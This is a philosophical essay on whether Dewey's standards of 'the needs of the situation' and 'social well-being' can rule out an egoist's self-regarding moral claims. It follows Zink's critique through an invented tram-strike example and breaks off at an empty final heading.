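# Whose needs count? Whether "social well-being" or "the needs of the situation" can rule out self-regarding moral claims

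## The question and what would count as an answer

John Dewey (1859–1952), the American pragmatist, held that an act is right if it meets the needs of the situation, and that social well-being is the standard for approving conduct. Sidney Zink (1941), in *A Critique of the Ethical Theory of John Dewey*, imagined an agent who agrees that one must meet the needs of the situation but adds that "the only real, valid needs are my own".

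The reply is awkward for a defender of Dewey because the agent accepts that situations have needs and that a right act meets them, and disputes only whose needs those are. The defender therefore has to say which needs count and why, without assuming that selfish conduct is wrong, since that is the point in dispute. Moral philosophers have tried to do this, and economists who measure welfare and judges who must decide whose needs a law protects have tried in their own ways.

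### Reading the right act off the case

Dewey's formula is an example of situated ethics, the view that people should work out the right act from the particular case, not from a fixed rule. He thought that traditional moral codes suited conditions that no longer existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he offered a method in place of a supreme principle. People judge what to do, act on the judgement, look at the consequences for everyone and revise. Moral particularists have since gone further and denied that principles settle what is right at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes their approach as bottom-up, because the features of an act in context determine its moral status. Many particularists add that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the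 fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason to keep quiet at a funeral.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a standard. It defines success in the stock market but is nearly useless for choosing shares. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a guide. Dewey's "Meet the needs of the situation" is a decent guide because it prompts people to collect facts, but the agent's reply challenges it as a standard. Zink asks only that a definition of the good let an observer tell, once the consequences of an act are known, whether they were good. It need not reveal in advance which act will turn out well. But if each person may choose which needs to consider, two observers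 with the same facts can reach opposite verdicts.

### The tram conductor

In a passage Zink quotes from *Outlines of Ethics*, Dewey illustrates his view with a tram conductor whose union has called a strike. The conductor considers particulars rather than an abstract principle: the present wage, what other work would suit and the chance of getting it, the reasons for the strike and its prospects, the family's needs and the children's schooling, and fellow members of the union. Dewey does not say whether the conductor should strike. His list does not mention the passengers, though it ends in an "etc." that might include them.

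Dewey gives no numbers either, so the figures here are invented to compare different standards on one case. There are 100 conductors. Striking costs each striker $10. If at least 80 strike, all 100 gain $30, including any who kept working. The strike costs 5,000 passengers $1 each. One conductor wants to work and says, "I need my wage."

If only this conductor's own money matters, working is almost always the better choice. If 80 or more of the others strike, the conductor gains $30 by working and $20 by striking. If 78 or fewer strike, the conductor breaks even by working and loses $10 by striking. Striking pays only when exactly 79 others strike, because one more striker then wins the $30 for everybody. The other 99 conductors face the same choice. Adding up the gains and losses of everyone concerned is a different calculation, and anyone who begins it has already decided that all of them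 count.

### Needs, wants and requirements

"I need my wage" sounds weightier than "I want my wage". People want many things they do not need, and they do not always want the things they do need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports a dispute over whether every statement of need is incomplete until it says what the thing is needed for. Mary might need a hat, for example, to avoid sunburn. The political philosopher Brian Barry concluded that needs carry no weight of their own, and that their importance depends entirely on the end that the needed thing serves. An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to hand one over. David Wiggins replied that some needs are different. In what he called the categorical sense, a person needs whatever they must have to avoid harm. Asking "what for?" then adds nothing, because avoiding harm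 is already part of what the word means.

The conductor's need for the wage could be of either kind. It is categorical if the conductor needs the $10 to feed a child, but a conductor who needs it to finish paying for a gramophone has a need only in the sense that the arsonist does. Needs also depend on timing. Everybody needs sleep, but someone who has just woken from a good night's rest gives nobody a reason to offer a bed, and a conductor with savings may need wages in general without needing this week's. Some critics even suspect that a need is just a desire that society has come to expect will be satisfied, as has happened with refrigerators and central heating. If they are right, the conductor's claim loses much of its special force, and so does any claim on behalf of the passengers.

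The way people ordinarily talk about needs counts against the agent in Zink's objection. If John has a migraine and needs a painkiller, someone else who has a painkiller has a reason to give it to him. One person's need can therefore give another person a reason to act, and an agent who says that only the agent's own needs are real is using the word "need" more narrowly than most people do. Most people could be wrong about what needs give them reason to do, so this doesn't refute the agent, but it does put some of the burden of argument on the agent.

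Even a grave need does not settle what kind of "ought" follows from it. Suppose the conductor will be evicted without the wage. Working may then be prudent, meaning that it best serves the conductor's own interests. It may also be morally permissible, meaning that the conductor does nothing wrong by working. But it is morally required only if joining the strike would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the difference with someone who can save either their own life or the lives of two strangers. Many people think that saving the strangers would be heroic, but that the person may choose not to. A standard can likewise rule out the conductor's claim that "morality requires me to work" while still permitting the conductor to work.

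Everyday speech blurs these distinctions, most of all in the phrase "I owe it to myself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the philosopher Marcus Singer's argument that nobody can literally owe themselves anything. He argued that whoever holds a right can release the other party from the matching duty, and that a duty from which people can release themselves at will does not bind them. He took the phrase as an emphatic way of saying that there is no moral objection to the act and that it would be foolish not to do it. Others reply that people often mean the phrase literally, and that accepting humiliation in order to fit in, for example, seems a moral failing even if it harms nobody else. If Singer is right, many self-regarding claims that sound like moral requirements are only claims about what is permissible and prudent, so a moral standard does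 not need to exclude them.

### Egoism and three self-regarding claims

Ethical egoism is the theory nearest to the agent's reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises that person's self-interest. Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Rational egoism resembles ethical egoism except that its "ought" is not specifically a moral one.

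Ethical egoists sometimes appeal to psychological egoism, the view that people can aim only at their own welfare. If that were true, nobody could fulfil a duty to meet other people's needs for their own sake. The evidence is against it. Daniel Batson and colleagues ran experiments on why people who feel empathy help others, testing a series of self-interested explanations. Subjects with high empathy went on helping when they could easily escape the distress of watching, and when they believed that nobody would know if they refused. Each time, the results fit better with the hypothesis that they wanted the other person to be better off. An egoist can still propose a selfish motive that Batson did not test, but the conductor cannot safely say that caring about the passengers is beyond human nature.

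Egoism also does not always recommend conduct that looks selfish. If the conductor works through the strike, workmates may remember it for years, and the invented figures leave that out. Egoists argue in this way that self-interest supports many familiar duties, since people who ignore the interests of others soon lose their cooperation. But the argument applies only to the extent that other people have the power to help or retaliate. A single passenger has very little power to do either, so the argument gives the conductor almost no reason to care about the passenger's dollar. An egoist might also tell the conductor to strike, based only on the conductor's own needs, so a standard does not answer the agent merely by recommending the strike.

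A self-regarding claim says that an act is right or required because it serves the needs of the person making the claim. The strongest version, the exclusive claim, is that only that person's needs count. A conductor who says this might mean that everybody, passengers included, ought to serve the conductor's needs, or that each person ought to serve their own. The second reading is ethical egoism, which G. E. Moore and others have tried to show contradicts itself.

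A weaker version, the priority claim, is that the agent's own needs count for more than the comparable needs of others. It has respectable defenders as long as it only says that agents may favor themselves. Samuel Scheffler, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that people care disproportionately about their own projects and that morality should reflect this by letting them give their own good extra weight, perhaps up to ten times as much. With a weight of ten, a conductor could refuse a $10 loss unless accepting it would spare other people more than $100. The conductor could also choose to bear the loss, because the extra weight is optional. It is harder to defend the claim that agents must give their own needs priority. That claim implies that a person who could keep nine units of some good or give ten to a stranger would sometimes be wrong to give the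 ten, which many people find hard to believe.

A good standard should probably allow the equal claim, which is that the agent's own needs count as much as anyone else's. Dewey put the conductor's wage among the facts to consider, and in a passage that Zink quotes, he described fairness as taking other people's interests into account "at the same rate of estimate as we rate our own". This restrains the conductor, but it also means that the conductor's $10 counts as much as $10 lost by anyone else. A standard that ruled out the equal claim would treat the agent as the one person whose needs do not matter. Some philosophers might still rule it out, because they hold that a person's own good gives that person only prudential reasons, not moral ones. Even on their view, the conductor's needs would give reasons to other people, such as the union officials who decide whether to call the strike.

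### Three questions for any proposal

A standard excludes a claim when the standard and the facts together make the claim false. To help judge whether a proposed standard does this, and with what drawbacks, we can ask whose needs it counts, whether we can state it without assuming what is right, and whether it gives the person making the claim a reason to accept it.

A standard's scope is the set of people whose needs it counts, and the choice of scope can decide a case before any needs are weighed. "The needs of the situation" could mean the needs of one conductor, of 100 conductors, or of 100 conductors and 5,000 passengers, with or without their families. Philosophers who write about needs disagree over scope too. Soran Reader, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a need makes a moral demand only on people who stand in a moral relationship to the person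 in need. To explain why a passer-by must rescue an unconscious stranger, she had to count even a brief encounter as a relationship. It is unclear whether selling someone a tram ticket would be enough. A wide scope rules out the exclusive claim at once, but the agent will want to know why the scope should be that wide.

Restrictions on needs most often go wrong by being circular. Suppose that someone answers the conductor by saying that only legitimate needs count, and explains this in two lines:

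> A right act is one that meets legitimate needs.
>
> A legitimate need is one that it is right to meet.

If we substitute the second line into the first, we get the claim that a right act meets the needs it is right to meet. The conductor can accept both lines and add that it is right to meet only the conductor's own needs. A union organiser who believes the opposite can accept both lines just as easily.

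A definition can contain a moral word without being circular. "If an act is just, it is permissible" connects two moral ideas and is still informative, provided that people can find out what is just without first knowing what is permissible. One test is to give the definition and all the facts to two people who disagree about whether the conductor should strike, and see whether they pick out the same needs. If their disagreement about the strike turns into a disagreement about which needs are legitimate, the definition relies on the verdict it was supposed to supply.

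The agent may understand the standard and still see no reason to adopt it. Zink noticed that Dewey, in his later work, seemed to recognise that he had to justify to the individual the demand to fit personal desires to the social good. Such a justification does not have to move everyone who hears it. People do not always withdraw a moral judgement when they learn that nothing could motivate the person concerned, and a conductor who stubbornly ignores a justification has not refuted it. The harder case is a conductor who knows all the facts, makes no mistake in reasoning and still has no ground for accepting the standard. A rational egoist would say that many conductors are in this position, and that they may admit that morality requires them to strike and still ask why they should do so. Some philosophers answer that morality binds such people anyway. If so, a standard could be correct without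 giving the person whose claim it excludes any ground for accepting it.

Defining needs without circularity can make it harder to give the agent a reason. A definition based on plain facts, such as the food a body requires or the rent a family owes, assumes no moral verdict. But the conductor can agree with every such fact about the passengers and still ask why it should affect the choice between working and striking. A definition that counts only the needs the conductor ought to care about supplies a reason, but it is circular because it already assumes a moral verdict.

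## Dewey's needs of the situation and Zink's objection

Dewey thought that people act mostly from habit, and that moral thinking starts when a habit stops working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usually happens because people lack the means they normally use, a change in circumstances makes an old habit harmful, or groups with different customs get in each other's way. A conductor who reports to the depot every morning does not deliberate about whether to work. The strike call makes that necessary, because the conductor is used to both turning up for work and standing by the union, and can no longer do both.

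### From blocked habit to tested act

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. The person imagines following each habit or impulse in turn, and reacts to the people and obstacles encountered. The conductor might picture walking past workmates at the depot gate, and then picture rent day without a wage. Mistakes made in imagination can be undone, unlike real acts. The rehearsal ends when the person finds a course that meets no serious resistance, and acts on it. Dewey thought people deliberate because they have too many preferences, not because they have none.

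A choice can restart action without being reasonable. An angry conductor might dwell on humiliating the manager and consider nothing else. For Dewey, a person chooses reasonably by considering all the competing habits and impulses and finding an act that combines them, usually in an altered form. He thought reason was a good working arrangement among desires rather than a separate power that holds them down. He also thought people often need more desires. Sympathy can check hatred, for instance, and curiosity and caution can then stop the sympathy from turning into meddling.

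The chosen act is also an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dewey took a value judgement to be a prediction that if a person does a certain thing, certain consequences will follow and people will value them. Its example is someone who loves ice cream but keeps getting stomach aches. After working out that lactose is the cause, this person considers giving up ice cream, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind, and chooses the lactose-free kind. If it tastes good and the aches stop, the judgement has passed its test. If not, the person reconsiders. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) reports that Dewey regarded valuation as a "special case" of his general method of inquiry.

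In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), Dewey wrote, in a sentence that McDonald quotes, that people must find the good of a situation "on the basis of the exact defect and trouble to be rectified". General ideas such as health and justice suggest what to look for, as knowledge of diseases does for a doctor, but the remedy depends on the particular case. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey added that people make valuations only when they have to bring about something lacking or protect something under threat. What a situation needs, then, is roughly whatever would put right what has gone wrong in it. In the ice cream example, one person has the trouble, tries the cure and judges the result, but the strike affects thousands of people, who may not agree on what has gone wrong.

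### The agent is part of the situation

Dewey considered the person who faces a situation to be part of it. Zink collects the relevant definitions from Dewey's early books. In *Outlines of Ethics* (1891), individuality has two sides, a person's particular capacities and particular surroundings, and "function" is the active relation between them. In *Study of Ethics*, the situation is the full co-ordination of the agent's powers and relations. Dewey gives the example there of a businessperson who plans around the available raw materials, transport, demand and competitors. How much these conditions matter depends partly on the person's own skill and resources, since someone who invents a better process can get more out of poor materials.

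On this view, two conductors who receive the same strike call may be in different situations, because one has savings and a second trade and the other has neither. That is sensible, but it also makes the objection possible. An agent who appeals to their own needs is appealing to something Dewey himself included in the situation. Dewey could have excluded such needs only by denying even that the conductor's needs count as much as anyone else's. He does mention other people in *Outlines of Ethics*, where he wrote that a moral law meets needs with respect to the wants, powers and circumstances of the individuals concerned. But the agent can accept this too and deny that the passengers are "concerned" in any sense that matters.

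### What Zink argued

Zink did not accuse Dewey of having no account of the good. He thought that Dewey had an adequate one, social well-being, and had obscured it by calling the good by half a dozen other names as if any of them would do. His argument that they will not do has four steps:

1. A definition of the good must pick out something that good cases share and bad cases lack.
2. How people find out what is good, and what it is like to experience it, are different matters from what the good is.
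3. Dewey's six other descriptions of the good are about how people find it or what experiencing it is like, so bad conduct can fit all of them.
4. Dewey therefore has to add that the good is social, and only this addition separates good from bad.

A follower of Dewey might reject the first step. Dewey attacked the belief in a single, fixed and final good, and insisted that the good of each situation is unique. But he also wrote in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* that growth is the only moral end, which sounds like a single good. Zink reconciles the two by saying that no two experiences of the good are alike but all may share a trait, just as different games of chess share the same rules. A reader whose comment appears in a footnote to the dissertation was not persuaded, and thought that for Dewey both the content and the form of the good can change. If the reader was right, Dewey could offer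 neither a general definition nor a general objection to an agent who counts only their own needs.

The second step is easier to accept. A chemist could follow Dewey's advice to examine all the conditions and consequences, and so could someone with no idea of what goodness is. The good cannot simply consist in knowing the good, because there has to be a good to know. Uniqueness does not distinguish good experiences from bad ones either, since bad experiences, such as the conductor's worst day on the trams, are also unique.

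Zink then goes through the six descriptions. He presents a dilemma for "that which meets the needs of the situation". If the phrase covers every need in the situation, Dewey still has to explain which ones are legitimate, and Zink thinks nothing in Dewey's general description would answer an agent who recognises only their own needs and calls social well-being irrelevant. If it covers only the proper needs, Dewey still has to explain what those are, and the definition is circular unless Dewey can identify them without first deciding which acts are right.

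Dewey also described the good as the exercise of function, which means using one's capacities to suit one's surroundings. Zink objects that agents may concentrate on whichever capacities and surroundings they like. A conductor with a gift for persuasion could exercise it by persuading everyone else to strike and then going to work. Describing the good as harmony does not exclude this, because Dewey treats each harmony among desires as peculiar to its situation and never says what form it must take. A conductor who cares about little except money may have few desires to harmonise.

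The other three descriptions are activity, growth and enriched meaning. People are always active in some way, and criminals who use their antisocial talents are as active as anyone. People can also grow in bad directions, and Zink gives the example of someone getting better at cheating their associates. "Enriched meaning" seems to Zink to be either another name for growth and activity or a kind of intellectual grasp, and Dewey would call the enjoyment of such a grasp good only if it also met the social standard.

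Zink argues that the six descriptions fail together as well as separately, mainly because they overlap. Harmony among a person's desires, for example, turns out to be the expression of the whole self, and harmony among the elements of a situation turns out to be meeting its needs. This shows that there are fewer distinct descriptions than there seemed to be, but not that they are useless together, since several vague descriptions can sometimes identify one thing. A better argument for his conclusion is that one person could apparently satisfy all six and still be selfish. A conductor could be skilled, energetic and at peace, keep learning and find life full of meaning, yet give no thought to the passengers.

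Dewey would have doubted that such a person could exist. In a passage that Zink quotes from the second edition of *Ethics*, Dewey wrote that only broad and generous interests really develop the self, and that people who cut themselves off from others stunt their own growth. In *Outlines of Ethics* he counted selfishness among the ways of failing to grow. This may be true of a miser who trusts nobody, but it is harder to believe of a conductor who is devoted to family, friends and music but indifferent to strangers on a tram. The conductor already has plenty of connections with other people, and caring about strangers too might add little to the conductor's development.

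### Why impartiality rather than partiality?

Zink has a second test for the descriptions. Virtues are the character traits that help bring about the good, so a definition of the good should let us work out, at least in general terms, which traits are virtues. The second edition of *Ethics* names wholeheartedness, persistence and impartiality as virtues. We can ask whether someone who knew only that the good is whatever meets the needs of the situation could work out that impartiality is a virtue.

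The needs of the situation do require impartiality in the sense of not letting prior theories or wishes affect what an inquirer finds. A conductor who ignores bad news about the strike will misjudge its chances. But by impartiality Dewey also meant an active interest in the welfare of others, and that does not follow from the need for accurate inquiry. The conductor might know exactly how much the passengers stand to lose and still give their losses no weight. Zink concludes that, until Dewey says that the needs of the situation include social well-being, partiality might meet them just as well. He also suggests that concern for others could hamper objective knowledge. For example, a conductor who pities the passengers might overestimate how much the strike will hurt them.

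One might object that no trait is a virtue in every case, so a list of virtues cannot be used to test anything. Zink replies that Dewey's view was less extreme. Dewey thought that the virtues blend into one another and that courage stands out in one situation and justice in another, but he did not think that cowardice or injustice sometimes becomes a virtue. He also tried to trace the virtues back to conscientiousness, the will to discover what is good. In the first edition of *Ethics*, he described the most exacting justice as that of an intelligence that gives "due weight to each desire and demand". But an agent who recognizes only their own needs thinks that everyone else's are due no weight.

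The argument from impartiality is harder to dismiss than the example of the imagined egoist. A follower of Dewey can say that few people are like the egoist and that we need not design a theory around them. But Dewey held that equal concern for others is a virtue, and his followers need to explain why, which they cannot do by appealing only to the needs of the situation.

### The reply that the standard is a method

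Dewey's best reply is that Zink has mistaken a method for a definition. On this view, "meet the needs of the situation" is an instruction to investigate, and someone who announces in advance that only one person's needs are valid has not investigated. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey called deliberation irrational to the degree that people hold an end so rigidly that they foresee only what would help them achieve it. People can also discover from the results that they misjudged what the situation needs, without first agreeing that selfishness is bad.

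Suppose the conductor decides that the only problem is the threat to this week's wage, and goes to work. If exactly 79 others have gone on strike, the strike fails because it is one person short, and the conductor ends up $20 worse off than if they had joined. Or the conductor may lose no money but find that nobody at the depot will speak to them, having not realised how much the company of workmates mattered. In both cases the conductor has misjudged the situation and can recognise the mistake. The method therefore does rule out some self-regarding claims, those that depend on a mistake about the facts or about what the agent will find satisfying.

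On Welchman's reading, Dewey thought that moral judgements are practical judgements in which people also ask how an act will affect their own character, because acting on a disposition can strengthen it and weaken other dispositions. A conductor who lets workmates down once may find it easier the next time. This is useful for the conductor to know, but it does not settle the dispute, because a person who thinks that only their own needs count may welcome a growing ability to disregard other people.

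An experiment also needs a criterion of success. Suppose that this time the conductor joins 79 others, and the strike succeeds. The conductor is $20 better off and thinks the trouble is over, while each passenger is $1 worse off and sees the strike itself as the trouble. They can agree on what happened but disagree about whether the act passed its test. Dewey's prediction that the consequences "would be valued", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, does not specify who has to value them. The ice cream example did not raise this question because only one person was eating it.

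If the agent decides whether the results are satisfactory, Dewey's method supports the exclusive claim for anyone who does not mind what happens to others. Much of *Human Nature and Conduct* suggests that the agent does decide. The habits and impulses that a reasonable chooser has to reconcile are the chooser's own, so the conductor weighs the passengers' losses only if already moved by some sympathy, loyalty or fear of complaint. Dewey did advise people to widen their range of passions, but a conductor without much sympathy may still ask what would be gained by acquiring more, and who would gain it.

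The other possibility is that the results must be satisfactory to everyone they affect. This requirement would rule out the exclusive claim, and Dewey evidently wanted it, since his method has people look at the consequences for everyone. But nobody discovers from the outcome of the strike that everyone's satisfaction counts. People have to decide that before they can judge from the outcome whether the experiment worked. If the egoist is at fault for settling whose needs matter before inquiring, Dewey seems to be at fault too.

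Dewey might answer that this decision is itself a hypothesis. A community could try counting everyone's needs, compare the results with those of a community of egoists, and adopt whichever way of life proved more satisfactory. Most people would probably prefer the first community. But the comparison raises the same problem, because egoists will want to judge both communities by how well they themselves would do in them. A clever egoist might prefer to live in the first community and secretly disregard other people's needs.

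Dewey's exchange with the philosopher Philip Blair Rice in the 1940s does not settle who should judge the results. Rice held that some evidence for value judgements consists of experiences that only the person who has them can observe, and that such evidence can still support an objective judgement. Dewey disputed the idea that any event is private by nature. On Rice's view, only the conductor can directly observe how satisfying the conductor's extra $20 is, while on Dewey's view the passengers can in principle find this out too. Either way, knowing exactly how satisfied the conductor is does not determine how much that satisfaction should count against a passenger's annoyance.

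Herbert Marcuse raised a related problem about whole societies in a review of *Theory of Valuation*. Dewey had distinguished unreasonable desires, which arise casually, from reasonable ones, which people form after considering the actual conditions, including the risks and available resources. Marcuse pointed out that the desires behind fascism could be reasonable in this sense, since fascists may calculate their means and risks very carefully. Dewey already had a reply to this objection. He held that once people learned that a set of values had arisen from a small group's efforts to keep its privileges, they would revalue the desires based on it. Marcuse thought this was far too optimistic, because an oppressive order can also satisfy widespread desires among the people living under it, including desires for protection, for power over an enemy and for relief from making their own decisions.

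Marcuse concluded that Dewey had preferred liberty and the release of individual potential before any test. If that is correct, including more people does not fully answer "satisfactory to whom?" A majority may find a situation satisfactory because it lets them oppress a minority, and a method that measured only satisfaction would count theirs in the situation's favor. Dewey would certainly have refused to count it, but he would then have had to explain why such satisfaction is illegitimate, which is the same problem he faced with the word "needs."

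Finding an act satisfactory is also different from having a duty to do it. In 1949, Morton White argued that Dewey's naturalism could not define moral judgements empirically while preserving their status as obligations. Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, thinks that White was wrong to present Dewey's view as a failed theory of obligation. If Dewey was not attempting such a theory, the criticism does not apply to him. But then the conductor who wants to know whether morality requires joining the strike learns only which act is likely to work well, and still has to ask whom it would work well for.

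A follower of Dewey can still give the conductor good advice, such as to count the likely strikers, check whether "I need my wage" is true this week, and imagine the next year at the depot as well as the next payday. This may persuade the conductor to strike. But if the conductor does it carefully, still prefers to work and does not care what happens to anyone else, the method gives no further ground for objecting. The objection has to come from social well-being, which Dewey in 1891 based on the postulate that what is really good for one person is good for all.

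## Dewey's social well-being and the charge of circularity

Dewey first based the social standard on faith. In *Outlines of Ethics* he said that people such as mathematicians, whose work may have no visible use in their lifetimes, need not prove its value to society before doing it. They act on the belief that developing their own abilities will also meet society's needs. He called this belief the Ethical Postulate. In the formal statement that Zink quotes, Dewey held that people who realise their individuality also realise "some community of persons of which the individual is a member", and that people who do their duty by the community satisfy themselves by the same conduct.

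If the postulate were true, the exclusive claim would be harmless, because a conductor who counted only their own needs, and understood them properly, would do what was good for everybody. But in the invented figures, a strike that just succeeds leaves a striking conductor $20 better off and the passengers $5,000 worse off in total. Dewey could reply that the $20 is not part of the conductor's real good, but he would then have to define a person's real good without including other people's good in it.

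The postulate is also unclear about whose good it covers. The formal statement refers only to the good of some community to which the person belongs. A conductor could accept it, take the union as that community, and give no thought to the passengers, since a successful strike may be very good for the union. Yet Dewey also imagined a worker who declares that what is really good for one person must turn out to be good for all.

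### The circle in the postulate

Zink was not sure that Dewey meant the postulate as an argument that the good is social. If he did, Zink thought, the argument was circular. Dewey had said that ethical theory does not invent the postulate but finds that moral practice relies on it. Zink's objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Dewey supports the postulate by saying that all moral conduct relies on it.
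2. Some people pursue only their own good and have no need of such a faith, so Dewey must deny that their conduct is moral.
3. He can deny this only by defining moral conduct as conduct with a social end.
4. He is entitled to that definition only if the good is social.
5. But the postulate was his reason for thinking that the good is social.

An egoist could argue in the same way for the opposite conclusion, by defining moral conduct as conduct that serves the agent and then claiming to discover that all moral conduct assumes that only the agent's good matters.

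Dewey's defence was that scientists assume nature is uniform without stopping to prove it, because the proof belongs to metaphysics, and that ethics could treat its own postulate in the same way. But someone who really doubted that nature was uniform could not use past experience to plan anything, whereas an egoist who rejects the Ethical Postulate can still plan, act and succeed. Dewey therefore cannot argue that everyone who deliberates has already accepted the postulate. Zink added that if the proof belongs to metaphysics, Dewey should at least have said where to find it.

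A defender of the postulate might say that the good is the development of everyone's abilities, not just one person's. Zink thought that this only postponed the difficulty. If the good includes only the abilities that people can exercise without getting in each other's way, Dewey has to say which abilities those are and why the others do not count. If it includes every ability, the postulate adds nothing, because whatever people do with their talents would then be good. Zink associated this second view with laissez-faire and the doctrine that might makes right, but did not think that Dewey held it.

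He also asked how anyone could tell which people act on the postulate. We could ask them or watch what they do. But if their faith leads them to choose some acts and avoid others, it is more than a hope about how things will turn out. They are using it as an ordinary standard of right and wrong, and it needs to be defended as one.

### What the later standard says

By 1908, when Dewey published *Ethics* with James Hayden Tufts, he was telling people to consider the common good explicitly, and no longer to develop themselves and trust that society would benefit. Edel's *Ethical Theory and Social Change* compares this book with the revised edition of 1932 and treats Dewey's part of the revision as effectively a new work. In *John Dewey’s Ethical Theory* (2020), Frega and Levine's collection of essays on the revised edition, Gregory Pappas argues that by 1932 Dewey started from particular situations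 in which people face a moral problem, and no longer from the self. Someone who starts from such situations does not have to assume that the agent's good and the community's good coincide.

Under the 1932 standard, people should approve happiness that also satisfies others, or at least does not make them suffer. They should enjoy things that also bring good to the people they are associated with, in relationships such as friendship, citizenship and the pursuit of science. The passengers presumably qualify as fellow citizens. But the conductor can meet a standard that forbids only suffering much more easily than one that requires satisfaction, since a passenger who loses a dollar is annoyed but hardly suffers. Dewey gave no rule for choosing between these two requirements when every course of action will disappoint somebody.

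For Dewey, desires supply people's aims, and the standard is a "cautionary direction" to look at the consequences, especially for other people's well-being, before approving an aim. He did not intend it to select particular acts. Zink could not tell whether Dewey meant the standard only to bring the consequences to people's attention or also to decide between them. An egoist can consider the passengers' losses and still make the same claim, so only a standard that decides between consequences excludes it. *Theory of Valuation* does not mention the standard, and after reading Dewey's work on the subject closely, Zink still did not know whether Dewey meant a thorough survey of consequences to replace the standard or to help people apply it.

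Dewey said more about what people need to do well. In several books he named science, art and companionship as general goods and complained that they were distributed accidentally and arbitrarily. In *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935) he described three enduring values: liberty, the development of people's capacities that liberty makes possible, and free inquiry and discussion. Zink argued that equality belonged with them. In Dewey's account, early liberals such as Jeremy Bentham had cared about liberty mainly as a remedy for injustice, and their doctrine lost its spirit once it no longer secured equal opportunity.

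Some of Dewey's remarks suggest that these values vary from one society to another. Courage may consist almost entirely of risking death for the community in one society, and of supporting an unpopular cause despite ridicule in another. In 1891 he even called justice a law of the society a person belongs to, which its institutions already embody imperfectly. For example, members of a privileged class may treat one another justly and everyone else unjustly, and the task is to extend the same justice to all. Zink objected that nobody could discover this task just by looking at the institutions. If justice means whatever relations exist, the society already has it, but if it means equality, the reformer is judging the society by an idea its institutions do not contain.

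Zink concluded that for Dewey the values stay the same, while the institutions that secure them differ. This interpretation helps Dewey answer the agent, because a standard based only on what each society valued would justify the exclusive claim in a society of egoists.

These goods and values make social well-being much more definite than "the needs of the situation", but several of them are already moral ideas. To find out what justice means in a particular case, Dewey wrote, people should see which consequences promote human welfare "in a fair and even way". This is little help to a reader who does not already know what is fair. The conductor can say that liberty includes the freedom to work during a strike, and the union organiser can say that equality requires everyone who would share the $30 to share the burden of winning it. Science, art and companionship are less open to this objection,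 because people who disagree about the strike can still agree on whether a child is learning or an old man has any friends. But a list of such goods does not specify whose learning or friendship counts. Dewey needed the moral idea of fair distribution for that.

### From social selves to social duties

Dewey explained why people should care about the common good by describing how they become who they are. A baby survives because others look after it, and it learns a language and habits that existed before it was born. He compared the way education changes a person to the way hydrogen changes when it combines with oxygen. He thought that a human being without relations to others would be an individual only in the sense that a stick of wood is, by being physically separate. The conductor's job, skills and union depend on other people, as does the practice of paying wages.

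However, the fact that other people form us does not show that we must serve them. A pickpocket learns the trade from others and needs crowds to practise it. Dewey conceded in *Human Nature and Conduct* that the unscrupulous pursuit of self-interest depends on social training and assistance just as much as benevolence does. Zink therefore distinguished two of Dewey's doctrines. "Morality is social" means that all conduct, good or bad, takes place among people who respond to it. "The good is social" means that people ought to care about one another's welfare. The facts about babies and language support only the first doctrine. Dewey did not always keep the two apart. In "Theories of Morals", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that the moral and the social quality of conduct are ultimately identical, a claim that could express either doctrine.

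Zink found that Dewey tried several times in his books to get from one doctrine to the other. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey compared asking why we should acknowledge what is right to asking why we should not put a hand in a fire. Other people make demands, and anyone who wants to live has to take some account of them. This gives the conductor only the prudential reason that egoists already recognise, and it hardly extends to a single passenger. Zink also pointed out that if actual social pressure decided what was right, morality would be whatever the group approved, which Dewey certainly did not believe.

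Dewey next suggested that some relationships contain duties. A person who becomes a parent takes on responsibilities, and a parent who uses the position to enjoy power over the children betrays it. Dewey sometimes described every relationship as a tacit contract of this kind, and he noted that even a thief resents being robbed. Zink objected that thieves can dislike losing their loot without believing that anyone had a duty to leave it alone, and that they meanwhile profit from other people's moral scruples. An unusually strong and clever thief might even accept a world in which everyone stole, expecting to do better than the others.

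The remaining possibility was that human beings have natural impulses that make social well-being good for them. In *A Common Faith*, Dewey wrote that they have impulses toward affection, compassion and justice. But he thought anger and rivalry were natural too, so he needed a reason to favor the kinder impulses. He also refused to list basic instincts. He thought psychologists who explained fear by an instinct of fear had only renamed what they were trying to explain, like people who once explained suction by nature's abhorrence of a vacuum. Zink replied that if people share definite traits, Dewey should say which of them make social well-being the proper human good, and that if every case of fear or pity is so particular that people share no such traits, there is no common human nature for a common good to suit.

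Zink concluded that Dewey had shown only that people can pursue social well-being, not that they should. Because Zink took social well-being to be both Dewey's definition of the good and Dewey's standard for judging conduct, he considered Dewey's theories of the good and of moral knowledge "left undemonstrated". He did not say they were false. He thought few people would deny that we should make our conduct compatible with the good of others, but he complained that Dewey had added no proof to what common sense already accepts.

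Zink set a very high standard of proof. He required a necessary connection between human nature and the good, so that we could not conceive of a being with that nature having a different good. It is doubtful whether any ethical theory meets this requirement. Even if psychologists found that every human being feels compassion, the conductor could ask why compassion should prevail over a stronger impulse to keep the $10. But if Dewey's standard is unproven, so is the egoist's claim that only one's own needs count, because the facts of human nature do not establish that either.

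### Claims and the right

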